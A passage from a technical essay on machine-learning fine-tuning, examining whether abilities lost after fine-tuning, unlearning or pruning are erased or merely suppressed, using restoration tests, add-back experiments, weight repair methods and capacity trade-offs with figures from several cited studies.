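| Tuned to omit twists, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Never learned twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

With a target score of 50%, the first tuned model passed the target within 30 steps and the control passed it between 300 and 3,000, so the first model's savings are above 90%. The second tuned model passed it between 30 and 300 steps, so its savings are positive but could be small. Measuring only at 3,000 steps would have shown no sign that the tuned models had kept any of the ability.

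These percentages are rough. All but one of the percentages in the full results are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that Jain and colleagues scored about 16 stories each time. The gap at 30 steps between 56% and 31% would then be nine stories versus five, which could easily be chance. The stronger evidence is that all six tuned models were ahead of the control at both 30 and 300 steps, although some had started ahead.

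Without a control, fast relearning has at least two explanations other than the ability having survived. First, the retraining may have taught the ability. If a developer retrains a model on 100 trivia questions and tests it on the same 100, a high score is no evidence that the old facts survived. Second, related abilities may have made relearning easier. For example, fine-tuning might erase the names of rivers but leave general knowledge of geography that helps the model relearn them. The control has to match the tuned model's general knowledge of geography, or the savings in retraining will partly reflect that knowledge. Such a control is hard to make if the same texts mention rivers and teach geography.

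Slow relearning is just as ambiguous. The learning rate may be too low, or the training material may be a poor match for the ability. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that some removal methods deliberately make later fine-tuning slower or harder. After such methods, relearning may be slow even if the ability is still there.

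### Mathematics after the loss of whole layers

Recovery after pruning shows how misleading a short test can be. Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting parts of it. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, deleted between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small language models, and then trained what was left on a mixture of tasks. They tracked six abilities, including school mathematics and function calling, which means writing a correctly formed request to a software tool. The figures are percentages of each original model's score:

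| Model | Mathematics: pruned | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million | Function calling: pruned | After 1 million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 38 | 58 | 0 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 21 | 29 | 0 | 54 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6 | 15 | 34 | 5 | 93 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 | 21 | 37 | 4 | 97 |

Both abilities had almost vanished, and their scores right after pruning gave no hint that one would return much faster. Part of the reason may be that function calling depends heavily on format. After pruning, Llama produced a readable request for only 6% of prompts and Qwen for none, so the test could hardly detect whether they still knew which tool to use. (The paper's advice to practitioners says that function calling and mathematics both recovered most slowly. For function calling, these results bear that out only for Qwen.)

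Dhoka and colleagues also ran short trials of up to 300,000 tokens and fitted curves to predict later recovery. According to the curves, Qwen would regain at most 10% of its original mathematics score and SmolLM2 at most 4%, however long they were trained. With more training, Qwen reached 29% and SmolLM2 reached 34%. They conclude that short trials cannot distinguish an ability that is recovering slowly from one that has stopped recovering.

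The experiment shows that a failed restoration test is weak evidence of erasure unless the retraining was long enough for an ability that recovers slowly to return. It doesn't show how much mathematical ability survived in the remaining layers, because some of the recovery was probably new learning. The retraining problems came from the training half of the same collection as the test problems, and there was no control model that had never learned mathematics.

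### Retraining on some facts and testing others

It is hard to build a control model that never learned the ability, because that would mean repeating a large model's original training without the relevant texts. Deeb and Roger avoid the need for this control when testing knowledge of facts. They divide the facts that a model is supposed to have lost into two groups, retrain it on one, and test it on the other. The facts must be independent, so that knowing the first group doesn't help the model guess the second. If the model still recovers the second group, the retraining cannot have taught it those facts.

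Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. If an unlearning method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should be the same as if the organization had been founded in 1949, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, the mutual information *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) between the weights after unlearning, *U*(*θ*), and the true answer, *Y*, is zero. Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so they use accuracy on the second group of facts as an estimate.

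One of their datasets asks for the years of major events in the twentieth century. They split the questions into five groups of 157, retrained on four groups and tested on the fifth. To allow for any general benefit of the retraining, they gave the original model the same retraining and calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

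When the unlearning methods had done little damage to other knowledge, the recovery rate for facts from the model's original training was at least 88% for all three methods tested. Most of these facts had therefore stayed in the weights.

The recovery rate slightly overstates recovery because it doesn't correct for guessing. With four options, a model that knows nothing is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 80%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which restores 83% of the original model's margin over guessing, so the conclusion still holds after the correction.

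Deeb and Roger also checked that the method doesn't find facts that were never there. They invented names with random birth years, took a model that had never seen them, and retrained it on four of the five groups. Its best score on the fifth group was 31.2%, not far above guessing. Since this is the highest of several results, some of the difference from guessing is probably luck.

To check whether the test could miss facts that were still present, the researchers needed a model that was certain to contain them. They taught a model another set of invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then trained it to stop giving some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held what it had learned. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of these birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%,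 so the test can evidently find facts that are present but hidden.

However, when a model had learned the birthdays in ordinary fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, close to what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently learned facts are stored less deeply and are easier to remove. They tested only one such dataset, but the result suggests that evaluations that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on facts from the original training.

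A low recovery rate still doesn't prove erasure. If the model suppresses each fact through a different part of the network, undoing the suppression for one group of facts may not restore the others. The method also needs facts that are independent of one another, which rules out most skills. A developer can't retrain a model on half of arithmetic and expect the other half to be unaffected. For a skill, the never-learned control remains the better test, despite the resources it requires.

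### Whether hiding an ability counts as unlearning

*Position* argues that researchers now use "unlearning" for almost any change that stops certain answers. It reserves the word for making a model match one retrained without the data. Many studies count an ability as forgotten when the model no longer gives the expected answer, so a model that refuses every question scores perfectly. But a model that had never seen the data would often give a partly correct answer, because it could reason from other things it knew.

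The paper also recommends restoration tests, with the retrained model as the reference, because a fact can come back even when unlearning has succeeded. If a newspaper asks a developer to remove its articles, but an encyclopaedia in the training data reports the same facts, the retrained model would still have learned them, so strict unlearning should leave them in place. Conversely, a model that no longer repeats the deleted texts has not unlearned them if it keeps a general skill that the retrained model would lack.

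Many developers only need the model not to answer. A shop that wants its assistant to stop discussing a rival's products doesn't need to care whether the product names remain in the weights. *Position* accepts this and objects only to calling the result unlearning. Deeb and Roger also acknowledge that safety may not require removal, but they prefer it because it is hard to establish that no prompt will bring the information back.

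Whether suppression is enough depends partly on who can change the model. If users can only send it prompts, the developer only has to worry about prompts that bring out the suppressed ability. But anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are published, and training it for another purpose may restore the ability by accident, as training on medical images did for the model that had learned to count.

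## Putting the ability or the old weights back to see whether the gain survives

The add-back test restores the lost ability, as a restoration test does, but then also measures the target ability again. If a model got better at mathematics because it lost knowledge of trivia, restoring that knowledge should undo some of the improvement.

Geneticists use the same reasoning in a rescue experiment. Fruit flies normally have red eyes, but flies with a broken copy of a gene called *white* have white eyes. The broken gene may be the cause, or the flies may carry another, unnoticed mutation. To find out, researchers breed flies with the same defect plus a working copy of the gene. If their eyes are red, the broken gene was responsible, but if they are still white, something else is probably the cause. In the running example of the developer who fine-tuned a model on word problems, the 20-point gain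 in mathematics corresponds to the white eyes, and the lost trivia to the broken gene.

It doesn't matter here whether the model suppressed the trivia or erased it, so researchers can put the old weights back. They can also bring the trivia back with a prompt or some retraining, as long as they test both abilities on the same restored model with the same prompt.

### Two ratios

Two numbers summarise the result. Ability recovered is the share of the loss that the restoration regains, and gain kept is the share of the target gain that remains afterwards:

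ability recovered = (restored score − tuned score) / (base score − tuned score), for the suppressed ability

gain kept = (restored score − base score) / (tuned score − base score), for the target ability

In the example, fine-tuning lowered trivia from 70 to 30 and raised mathematics from 40 to 60. Suppose a restoration brings trivia back to 66 and leaves mathematics at 58. Ability recovered is 36/40 = 0.90 and gain kept is 18/20 = 0.90, so most of the gain in mathematics did not require most of the loss in trivia.

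Another restoration might give 50 on trivia and 50 on mathematics, so both ratios are 0.50. This result is much less informative. The return of trivia may have lowered the mathematics score, but undoing half of the fine-tuning could have the same effect even if the two abilities were unrelated. If both scores moved in proportion to the weights, every model on the way from the tuned weights to the base weights would have ratios that add up to 1. The first restoration is informative because its ratios add up to 1.8.

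The ratios are only as precise as the scores. If the mathematics test has 1,000 questions and the tuned and restored models disagree on 10% of them, the 2-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 points. Gain kept could then be anywhere from 0.80 to 1.00, even ignoring the uncertainty in the original gain. If fine-tuning had added only 4 points instead of 20, the same 2-point margin of error would be half of the gain, and the ratio would be almost useless.

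### Random restorations of the same size

A restored model needs a control, because almost any change to the tuned weights could lower the target score. The control undoes the same amount of the weight change, but in randomly chosen weights instead of those that bring back trivia. Geneticists may use a similar control when they insert a gene into a fly. Because insertion itself can disturb the fly, they also insert the carrier DNA without the gene.

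In this invented case, the targeted restoration costs half of the gain in mathematics. The last two rows are alternative results for the control:

| Restoration | Trivia | Mathematics | Ability recovered | Gain kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Targeted | 66 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Random, if mathematics is fragile | 34 | 51 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Random, if mathematics is robust | 34 | 59 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

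If the mathematics score is 51 after the random restoration, the return of trivia explains hardly any of the damage. If the score is 59, the damage is specific to the targeted restoration, but the return of trivia may still not be the cause.

Researchers can match the real and sham restorations by the number of weights they put back or by the total distance those weights move. The two measures can differ a lot, since putting back a million weights that barely changed during fine-tuning moves the model less than putting back a million that changed greatly. Ideally the sham restoration would match on both, and researchers would repeat it with several random choices of weights. If they bring trivia back by retraining, the equivalent control is the same amount of retraining on unrelated material.

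### Taking the noise out of a weight change

Weight interpolation is the simplest way to put old weights back. It mixes the two models in a fixed proportion:

mixed weights = (1 − *α*) × base weights + *α* × tuned weights

With *α* = 1 this is the tuned model, and with *α* = 0 it is the base model. Interpolation moves every weight back by the same fraction, so it does not separate the changes that helped from those that did damage.

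Abro and Tahir try to separate them with a repair that removes the noisy residue they blame for the damage. For each weight matrix, the repair uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to rewrite the change made by fine-tuning as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. Pure random noise would produce many patterns, all with strengths below a calculable limit, so the repair keeps only the patterns that clearly exceed it. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength. In one matrix from a Llama model, 30 patterns passed and 3,042 did not. The repair then adds the surviving patterns to the base weights. It needs no training data.

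They fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks each and tested the 14 tuned models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. There are three measures of a repair. Healing, which is the same as ability recovered, is the average share of the loss regained on the 30 damaged scores. Preservation is the share kept of the 55 gains, which nobody had trained for. Target retention is the repaired model's score on the target task as a percentage of the tuned model's score.

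| Method | Healing | Preservation | Target retention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spectral repair | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 |
| Interpolation | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 |
| Forgetting-aware pruning | 86.9 | −6.2 | 77.8 |

Spectral repair beats interpolation mainly by keeping more of the incidental gains. Interpolation regained 76% of the losses and kept 56% of these gains, which is better than a proportional exchange, where the two percentages would add up to 100. Interpolation's measured results are therefore the fair baseline for a cleverer method.

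Target retention is the repaired model's whole score divided by the tuned model's, whereas gain kept counts only the improvement over the base model. Suppose the tuned model scores 60 and the repaired model keeps 97.3% of that, or 58.4. If the base model scored 40, gain kept is 0.92. If it scored 55, gain kept is 0.68, and if it already scored 58.4, the repair has wiped out the whole gain. Abro and Tahir describe a target retention of 0 as keeping none of the gain, but by their formula it would mean getting every question wrong. In their results, target scores barely fell on average, which is good evidence against strong dependence where the original gains were large.

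In the most extreme case, a Qwen model fine-tuned on medical questions fell from 93.0% to 1.1% accuracy on school arithmetic problems. Spectral repair recovered 87.6% of the lost accuracy, bringing the model to about 82%, while interpolation, the simpler method, recovered 92.3%.

The repair also affected refusals, although it used no safety data. Training on a pronoun puzzle lowered the same Qwen model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 81.0%, and the repair raised it to 94.5%. The corresponding Llama model regained about two thirds of its loss. But medical training raised Qwen's refusal rate from 95.0% to 99.5%, and the repair lowered it to 91.5%, so the repair can also leave a model refusing fewer harmful requests than it did before fine-tuning.

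The last row of the table shows how the add-back test can mislead. Forgetting-aware pruning scores each changed weight and resets about 90% of the changes to zero. It reversed slightly more of the losses than spectral repair did, but the target score fell to 78% of its tuned level. A researcher who had tried only pruning might have concluded that the target gains depended on the losses. Spectral repair, applied to the same tuned models, reversed nearly as much of the losses and left the target scores almost intact, so most of the fall came from how pruning restored the weights.

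### Restoring the weights that changed most

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* that up to 90% of parameter updates do nothing to improve a model's knowledge. They trained Llama models to answer questions about places and sorted the training facts by how often the base model could already complete them. They ranked the weights by how much they had changed relative to their original size, then restored the most-changed ones to their old values.

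These are the test accuracies for LLaMA-3-8B after training on 1,920 facts. The columns show how often the base model already got the training facts right.

| Weights restored | Never | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.0 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
| 20% | 54.8 | 58.3 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 22.1 | 60.0 | 6.9 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

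Restoring 20% of the weights improved all five models, by nearly 10 points where the training facts had been new. The claim's 90% of updates refers to these same restorations, because the 20% of weights that changed most account for about 92% of the total relative change. Restoring 60% of the weights left every model close to zero.

Relative change also exaggerates the importance of tiny weights. A weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0011 has a relative change of 10, while one that goes from 0.1 to 0.2 has a relative change of 1, although it moved a hundred times as far. The restored 92% may therefore account for a much smaller share of the distance the weights moved.

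The collapse at 60% is harder to interpret. Restoring all the weights would give the base model, which still has its original knowledge, so the facts have probably not disappeared. The partly restored model may have lost the question-and-answer format, or its old and new weights may not work together.

The scores on the training facts are the closest measure here of whether the gain survives. After 20% of the weights were restored, four of the five models trained on 1,920 facts scored slightly higher on those facts. The exception was the model trained on facts the base model had never got right, which fell from 16.6% to 15.2%, or about 27 facts. The loss is small, but this was the only model that had to learn its facts from nothing. Among the models trained on 240 facts, the one trained on the best-known facts lost 10 points on its training facts and 7.5 on the test. "Without harm" is therefore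 true of most of these models, but not all.

Restoring a random set of weights would show whether it matters that these were the most-changed ones. Abro and Tahir cite experiments with DARE in which tuned models still worked after 90% to 99% of the individual weight changes were removed at random, provided the remaining changes were scaled up to compensate. It is therefore not very surprising that a model still works after a large restoration. The improvement that Ye and colleagues found is more interesting because it suggests that some of the changes were harmful.

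### A repair that switches itself off

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores abilities without changing the tuned weights. It adds a small side network that takes the model's internal signals as input and corrects the final ones. A second network generates the side network's weights for each new tuned model, based on how fine-tuning changed the model's signals on 150 general prompts. The side network increases the number of parameters by about 0.13%.

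They fine-tuned two base models separately on each of 12 tasks. They trained the network that generates the repairs on the models for nine of these tasks and ran the main test on the models for the other three: classifying contract clauses, recognising requests to a voice assistant, and answering questions that require some arithmetic about a text. After repair, these six models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on 15 general benchmarks. On the tasks they were tuned for, they kept 99.5% of their average score from before the repair.

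Both percentages are again ratios of whole scores. Averaged over the six tuned models, the general score was 60.2 before fine-tuning, 49.6 after it and 56.2 after the repair. The tuned models had 82% of the base score before the repair. Ability recovered is (56.2 − 49.6) / (60.2 − 49.6), or about 0.62. It was 0.77 for the Qwen models and 0.50 for the Llama models.

Even the 0.62 reflects some new learning as well as recovery. The researchers trained their repairs on labelled examples, mostly from the training portions of the same benchmarks. On a set of hard science questions, the base Qwen model scored 51.4, the version tuned on reading questions scored 59.9, and the repaired version scored 70.4. The tuned version had not lost this ability, so the repair must have taught the model something new about that test.

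The 99.5% has an even simpler explanation, which is that the correction is off during the target test. The side network has a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the correction. Training pushes the gate towards 1 on general prompts and towards 0 on prompts from the target task, and the deployed system turns the correction off completely when the gate is below 0.1. The model then answers with exactly the tuned weights and signals, so it keeps its target score.

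This is a sensible design for a product, but it can't show whether the gain depended on the loss. A developer could get the same result by keeping both the base model and the tuned model and sending each question to the better one. In an add-back test, the restored ability has to be present while the model does the target task.

Tang and colleagues also tried keeping the correction on for every prompt. The Qwen models' general scores rose further, and their scores on the target tasks fell. This fits the idea that the general abilities interfere with the target task. However, the correction was trained on general questions and was never trained to produce right answers on the target task, so it might disrupt that task for reasons unrelated to the abilities it restores. Testing an equally large correction that restores nothing useful would help separate the two explanations.

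### Reverting one part and keeping only that part

To find out which part of a weight change produced the gain, researchers can reset one part of the tuned model to its old values (reversion) and measure how far the target score falls. This tests whether the part is necessary. They can also reset everything except that part (retention) and measure how much of the gain remains, which tests whether the part is sufficient.

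A reversion on its own can be very misleading. Suppose the weight change consists of two parts, A and B:

| How the parts support the gain | Revert A | Keep only A |
|---|---|---|
| A does nothing | Costs nothing | Recovers nothing |
| Either part is enough | Costs nothing | Recovers everything |
| Each part contributes half | Costs half | Recovers half |
| Both parts are needed | Costs everything | Recovers nothing |

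Reverting A gives the same result in the first two rows, although A is useless in one and can do the whole job in the other.

In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) ran both tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned the last six blocks of its image network on several classification tasks, including one with artificial financial charts. Each block has an attention part, which passes information between regions of the image, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each region. They looked separately at the attention part's value-output (VO) weights, which determine what information is passed on.

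| Task | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Cost of reverting MLP | Share of gain from MLP alone | Cost of reverting VO | Share of gain from VO alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial charts | 13.6% | 98.5% | 1.4 points | 0.989 | 0.0 points | 0.808 |
| Satellite images | 47.0% | 97.7% | 2.4 points | 0.960 | 1.0 point | 0.869 |
| Aircraft types | 31.1% | 74.3% | 12.7 points | 0.682 | 6.1 points | 0.428 |

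On the charts, reverting the MLP part lowered accuracy by only 0.0141, or 1.4 points, but keeping the MLP part alone recovered 98.9% of the gain. Reverting the MLP part is the same as keeping all the other changes, so those changes alone recovered about 98% of the gain. Either set of changes could produce almost all of the gain without the other, so the small drop from reverting the MLP part doesn't show that it hardly mattered.

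The overlap was smaller on the aircraft task, where the model lost 29% of its gain without its MLP changes and 32% with only those changes.

### How redundancy hides a contribution

Accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class has the highest score, by any margin. If two parts of a weight change both raise that class's score, one may be enough to make it the highest, and the other then only widens the margin.

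Liao and colleagues measured this lead, which they call the margin, as the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. On the charts, the tuned model's average margin was 7.6. Reverting the VO part lowered it to 6.1 without changing the accuracy. Reverting the MLP part lowered it to about 2.5, but the model still classified nearly every chart correctly.

On the charts task, the MLP part, the VO part and the remaining attention weights, each kept alone, recovered 0.989, 0.808 and 0.337 of the gain in accuracy. These shares add up to 2.13, so the parts must overlap heavily by this measure. Their shares of the gain in margin were 0.687, 0.283 and 0.147, which add up to only 1.12. Much of the overlap on this task therefore seems to arise because accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margin.

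The same effect can distort an add-back test. If the tuned model solves its target math problems easily, restoring its knowledge of trivia might seriously weaken its mathematical ability without lowering its score. A harder test, or a continuous measure such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer, would be more likely to reveal the damage.

Liao and colleagues also checked whether the choice of weights mattered. They kept ten random subsets of the changes, each with as many weights per layer as the VO part, or one sixth of the total. On the charts, these subsets still recovered about 0.56 of the improvement in cross-entropy loss, a continuous measure of error, compared with 0.75 for the VO weights. The VO weights also beat all ten random subsets on every other task.

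This control matches the number of weights, but not how far they moved. We can also learn little from it about the MLP part, which contains four times as many weights as the VO part, so some of the MLP's 0.989 may be due to its size.

### Components that make up for a missing one

Redundancy is only one reason the gain may survive a reversion. Another is self-repair, in which other components change what they contribute when one component is lost, without further training. Liao and colleagues cite earlier examples from language models. One involves sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" into the answer. When researchers disable those heads, backup heads that had contributed little take over some of the copying. In another example, called the Hydra effect, later layers compensate when researchers disable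 an earlier layer.

In ordinary redundancy, both parts do the job all along, whereas in self-repair the replacement starts only after the removal. Both keep the final answer correct, so the drop in performance after a single reversion doesn't show which one occurred.

Liao and colleagues originally predicted that removing the VO part would reduce performance only slightly, and that keeping it alone would therefore recover at most a quarter of the gain. It recovered more than that in all five settings, between 43% and 87%.

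In another experiment, they identified directions in the VO weights that seemed to represent the financial patterns in the charts. Removing these directions from the fully tuned model lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points. A similar removal in a model that had kept mainly the VO changes lowered accuracy by about 31 points more than removing random directions did. The two procedures differed slightly, and both could also remove some of what the base model had learned. Still, the same kind of edit looked much less serious when other changes could support the answer.

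The same problem can arise when researchers try to restore a suppressed ability. If two parts of the weight change are each enough to stop the model from answering trivia questions, reverting only one will leave the trivia score at 30, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that neither part was responsible. Reverting both would restore the ability. A thorough test therefore reverts parts singly and in combination, and also keeps each part in turn while reverting the rest.

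### When the gain disappears

Suppose a restoration brings trivia back to 66 and lowers mathematics to 44, while a random restoration of the same size leaves mathematics at 59. Gain kept is only 0.20, and general fragility doesn't explain the loss. This result doesn't by itself show that the model had to give up trivia to get better at mathematics.

The result fits that conclusion, but it would also occur if the improvement and trivia recall merely shared parameters. Fine-tuning changes whichever weights reduce the error on the training examples fastest, some of which trivia recall may have relied on. Restoring those weights undoes both the improvement and the damage. Other weights might have supported the same improvement without harming trivia recall, but nothing in the training favored them. In that case the gain depends on this particular set of changes, which happened to damage trivia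 recall, but it didn't require that damage.

A targeted restoration may also partly reverse the mathematics training, and do so more than a random one does. The pruning results above show how easily this can happen. A different restoration method might still produce a model with both abilities, and one such model would refute the claim that they are incompatible. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, although it becomes stronger as researchers try more methods. Even if the mathematics gain does depend on losing trivia, the add-back test can't show whether the cause is interference or a shortage of capacity, because restoring trivia would make mathematics worse in either case.

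### When the gain survives

A surviving gain is easier to interpret. If the restored model scores 66 on trivia and 58 on mathematics, one set of weights can support both. The developer then cannot claim that a model of that size has no room for both, as long as the restoration added no parameters. This holds even if redundancy or self-repair helped keep up the mathematics score, because the claim is about what the whole model can do, not which part does it.

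The loss may still have helped during training. Perhaps the model's habit of recalling familiar answers initially kept it from learning to calculate, and suppressing that habit let it learn. Once it had learned the new procedures well, the trivia could return without harm. Geneticists have the same difficulty with genes that matter only while an embryo is developing, because restoring such a gene in an adult may change nothing. Both ratios could be 0.90 even if the same fine-tuning would have raised the mathematics score to only 52 with trivia intact throughout. To find out, the developer would have to train another model and preserve its trivia from the start.

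## When a gain requires a loss: measuring whether capacity has run out

Under the storage limit that Marek and colleagues cite, 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters has room for at least 2 billion bits. A list of facts takes up very little of that. If fine-tuning teaches the model 10,000 facts, each selecting one answer from 1,000 equally likely ones, each fact needs about 10 bits. Together they need about 100,000 bits, or 0.005% of 2 billion.

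Even a full model would only have to lose about as much information as it gains. If it stored five million facts of this kind, making room for 10,000 more would mean losing 0.2% of them. In the running example, the model lost more than half of its trivia knowledge. A shortage of storage could explain such a large loss only if fine-tuning removed far more than it needed to, or if the ability to solve word problems took up far more space than a list of facts. The second is hard to rule out, because skills are much harder to measure in bits than facts are.

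A limit in bits per parameter also doesn't show how full a particular model is or how much it can compute at once. Two models of the same size have the same limit but may have very different amounts of unused capacity. In their own experiments, Marek and colleagues used model size and prediction error as stand-ins for stored information rather than measuring it.

### The trade-off frontier

Researchers can avoid counting bits by asking which combinations of abilities a model of a given size can have. A trade-off frontier is the best possible score on one ability at each level of another. For trivia and mathematics,

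frontier(*t*) = the highest mathematics score over all possible weights that give a trivia score of at least *t*

Suppose the frontier for the model in the running example passes through these points:

| Trivia score of at least | Best possible mathematics score |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | 66 |
| 50 | 63 |
| 62 | 60 |
| 70 | 56 |

The base model scored 70 on trivia and 40 on mathematics. Its mathematics score was 16 points below the frontier, so it could have gained 16 points there without losing any trivia. The tuned model scored 30 on trivia and 60 on mathematics, but a model with 60 on mathematics could have kept 62 on trivia. The gain in mathematics therefore required only 8 of the 40 points lost on trivia, and better training could have avoided the other 32.

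Nobody can draw the true frontier of a real model, because that would mean trying every possible setting of the weights. Training a model shows only that its particular combination of scores is possible. New training methods can therefore only expand the known frontier, and a trade-off among the models trained so far may disappear when somebody trains a better one. Even if the true frontier slopes downwards, the cause could be either a shortage of capacity or interference between the two abilities.

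### English and Spanish in six million parameters

Marek and colleagues came close to tracing a frontier by using models small enough to run out of capacity. They trained 6-million-parameter models from scratch on mixtures of English and Spanish, varying the share of Spanish between models and training each until it stopped improving. They measured the loss on each language, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to real text. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages. The models were trained on both languages throughout, so the trade-off can't result from learning one after the other.

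They then fine-tuned two models of this size on Spanish. One had originally been trained on about 120 million tokens (20 per parameter) and the other on about 100 billion (17,000 per parameter). The first ratio is near the one that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The second is extreme, but developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run.

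To limit forgetting, they used replay, which mixes old material into the new training. The model minimises

total loss = loss on the new task + *λ* × replay loss

where *λ* sets how much the old material counts. The replay loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's predictions on the old material have moved from the base model's. At each point in a text it is

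KL = sum over every possible next token *v* of *p*(*v*) × ln[*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)]

where *p* is the probability from the base model and *q* is the one from the tuned model. Suppose that after "The river through Vienna is the", the base model gives "Danube" a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative 0.2. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 2 + 0.2 × ln(1/3), or about 0.33. If the probabilities don't change, it is zero.

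Marek and colleagues had a frozen copy of the base model generate the text to replay, so replay doesn't require the original training data, which developers often keep secret. In a small test of the idea, a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition, in that order. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one without replay, but it forgot none of them when it replayed examples it had generated itself.

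In the Spanish experiment, the model with 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The model with 17,000 had to trade. A weak penalty let it learn Spanish at the expense of English, and a strong one protected English at the expense of Spanish. The two models were the same size, so Marek and colleagues conclude that the shorter training had left room for Spanish. (This spare room is not an advantage in itself. The model had it because it had learned less English.)

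Long training might also make a model's weights harder to change safely, even if there is room left. In another experiment, which supports this possibility, they trained 6-million-parameter models to the same English loss with different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. They then fine-tuned all the models to the same Spanish loss. Models first trained at a high learning rate forgot less, with or without replay. Since the models had the same size and English loss, forgetting seems to depend on how they learned English as well as how much they learned. The models trained on both languages from the start are therefore better evidence of a real limit, because they never had to adapt.

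### Replay matters more than size

If limited capacity causes forgetting, larger models should forget less. Marek and colleagues compared models of several sizes that had reached the same English loss, and fine-tuned each until it reached a set Spanish loss or had gone through the data 100 times. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small models didn't reach it. The larger ones forgot less, as expected, but they had also reached the same English loss after training on less text, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training length.

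The researchers then varied both model size and training length, training on general web text and then on mathematical web text. They expressed forgetting as wasted training, so a score of 90% means that the tuned model predicts general text only as well as if it had originally trained on 10% fewer tokens. Among models with the same starting loss, the larger ones again forgot less. But replay with *λ* = 10 had a much bigger effect than size and removed most of the forgetting, so these models could have avoided most of it without being larger.

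A test on a more realistic model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, shows that the form of replay matters too. Marek and colleagues taught it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty prevented almost all of the loss, whether the old material came from the model itself or from the public training data of a different model. Ordinary training to predict the next token in the other model's data caused more forgetting than no replay at all. They suggest that this training forced the model to learn yet another kind of text. A developer who tried only this kind of replay might wrongly conclude that the loss was unavoidable.

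Most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters and one new task. They show that a small model can run out of capacity, and that forgetting also happens in models that still have spare capacity. They don't show how close today's large models are to running out.

### Smaller steps, similar gains

A high learning rate can push a model through a region where it loses old abilities, even if another route would have led to the same gain. In the English and Spanish experiments, once the learning rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. Lowering the rate beyond that point didn't reduce forgetting.

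Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, tested learning rates on two specialised tasks, medical calculations from patient notes and matching products to shoppers' searches. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind, which trains a model to imitate example answers. A learning rate of 0.000001 usually gave about the same score on the target task as rates 5 or 20 times higher, and preserved much more of the models' general ability. In some cases the lower rate still caused some general loss, and in others it gave a noticeably lower target score.

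At the low rate, Lin and colleagues also compared ways of limiting the remaining loss. These are average scores for three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters:

| Method | Medical calculations | General abilities |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| Penalty for moving the weights | 50.6 | 69.7 |
| Less emphasis on tokens the model finds improbable | 50.1 | 71.7 |
| Averaging the base and tuned weights | 19.8 | 72.7 |

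Each method in the table has lower medical accuracy and higher general ability than the one above it, but this doesn't establish that the four methods lie on a frontier, where a gain on one measure requires a loss on the other. On one model, Gemma3-4B, another method, which changes how much each training example counts, scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning on both medical accuracy (56.7 against 55.9) and general ability (69.1 against 67.3). Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore probably not reached the frontier for that model.

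Lin and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the general loss for a given improvement *Δ* on the target task. With *s* as the size of each training step, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ as constants that depend on the model and data, it is

general loss ≤ *k*₁*Δ* + *k*₂*Δ*²*s*

Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first, so the upper limit on the loss never reaches zero. The actual loss could still be zero, because the limit only rules out losses above it.

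### The same gain with and without the loss

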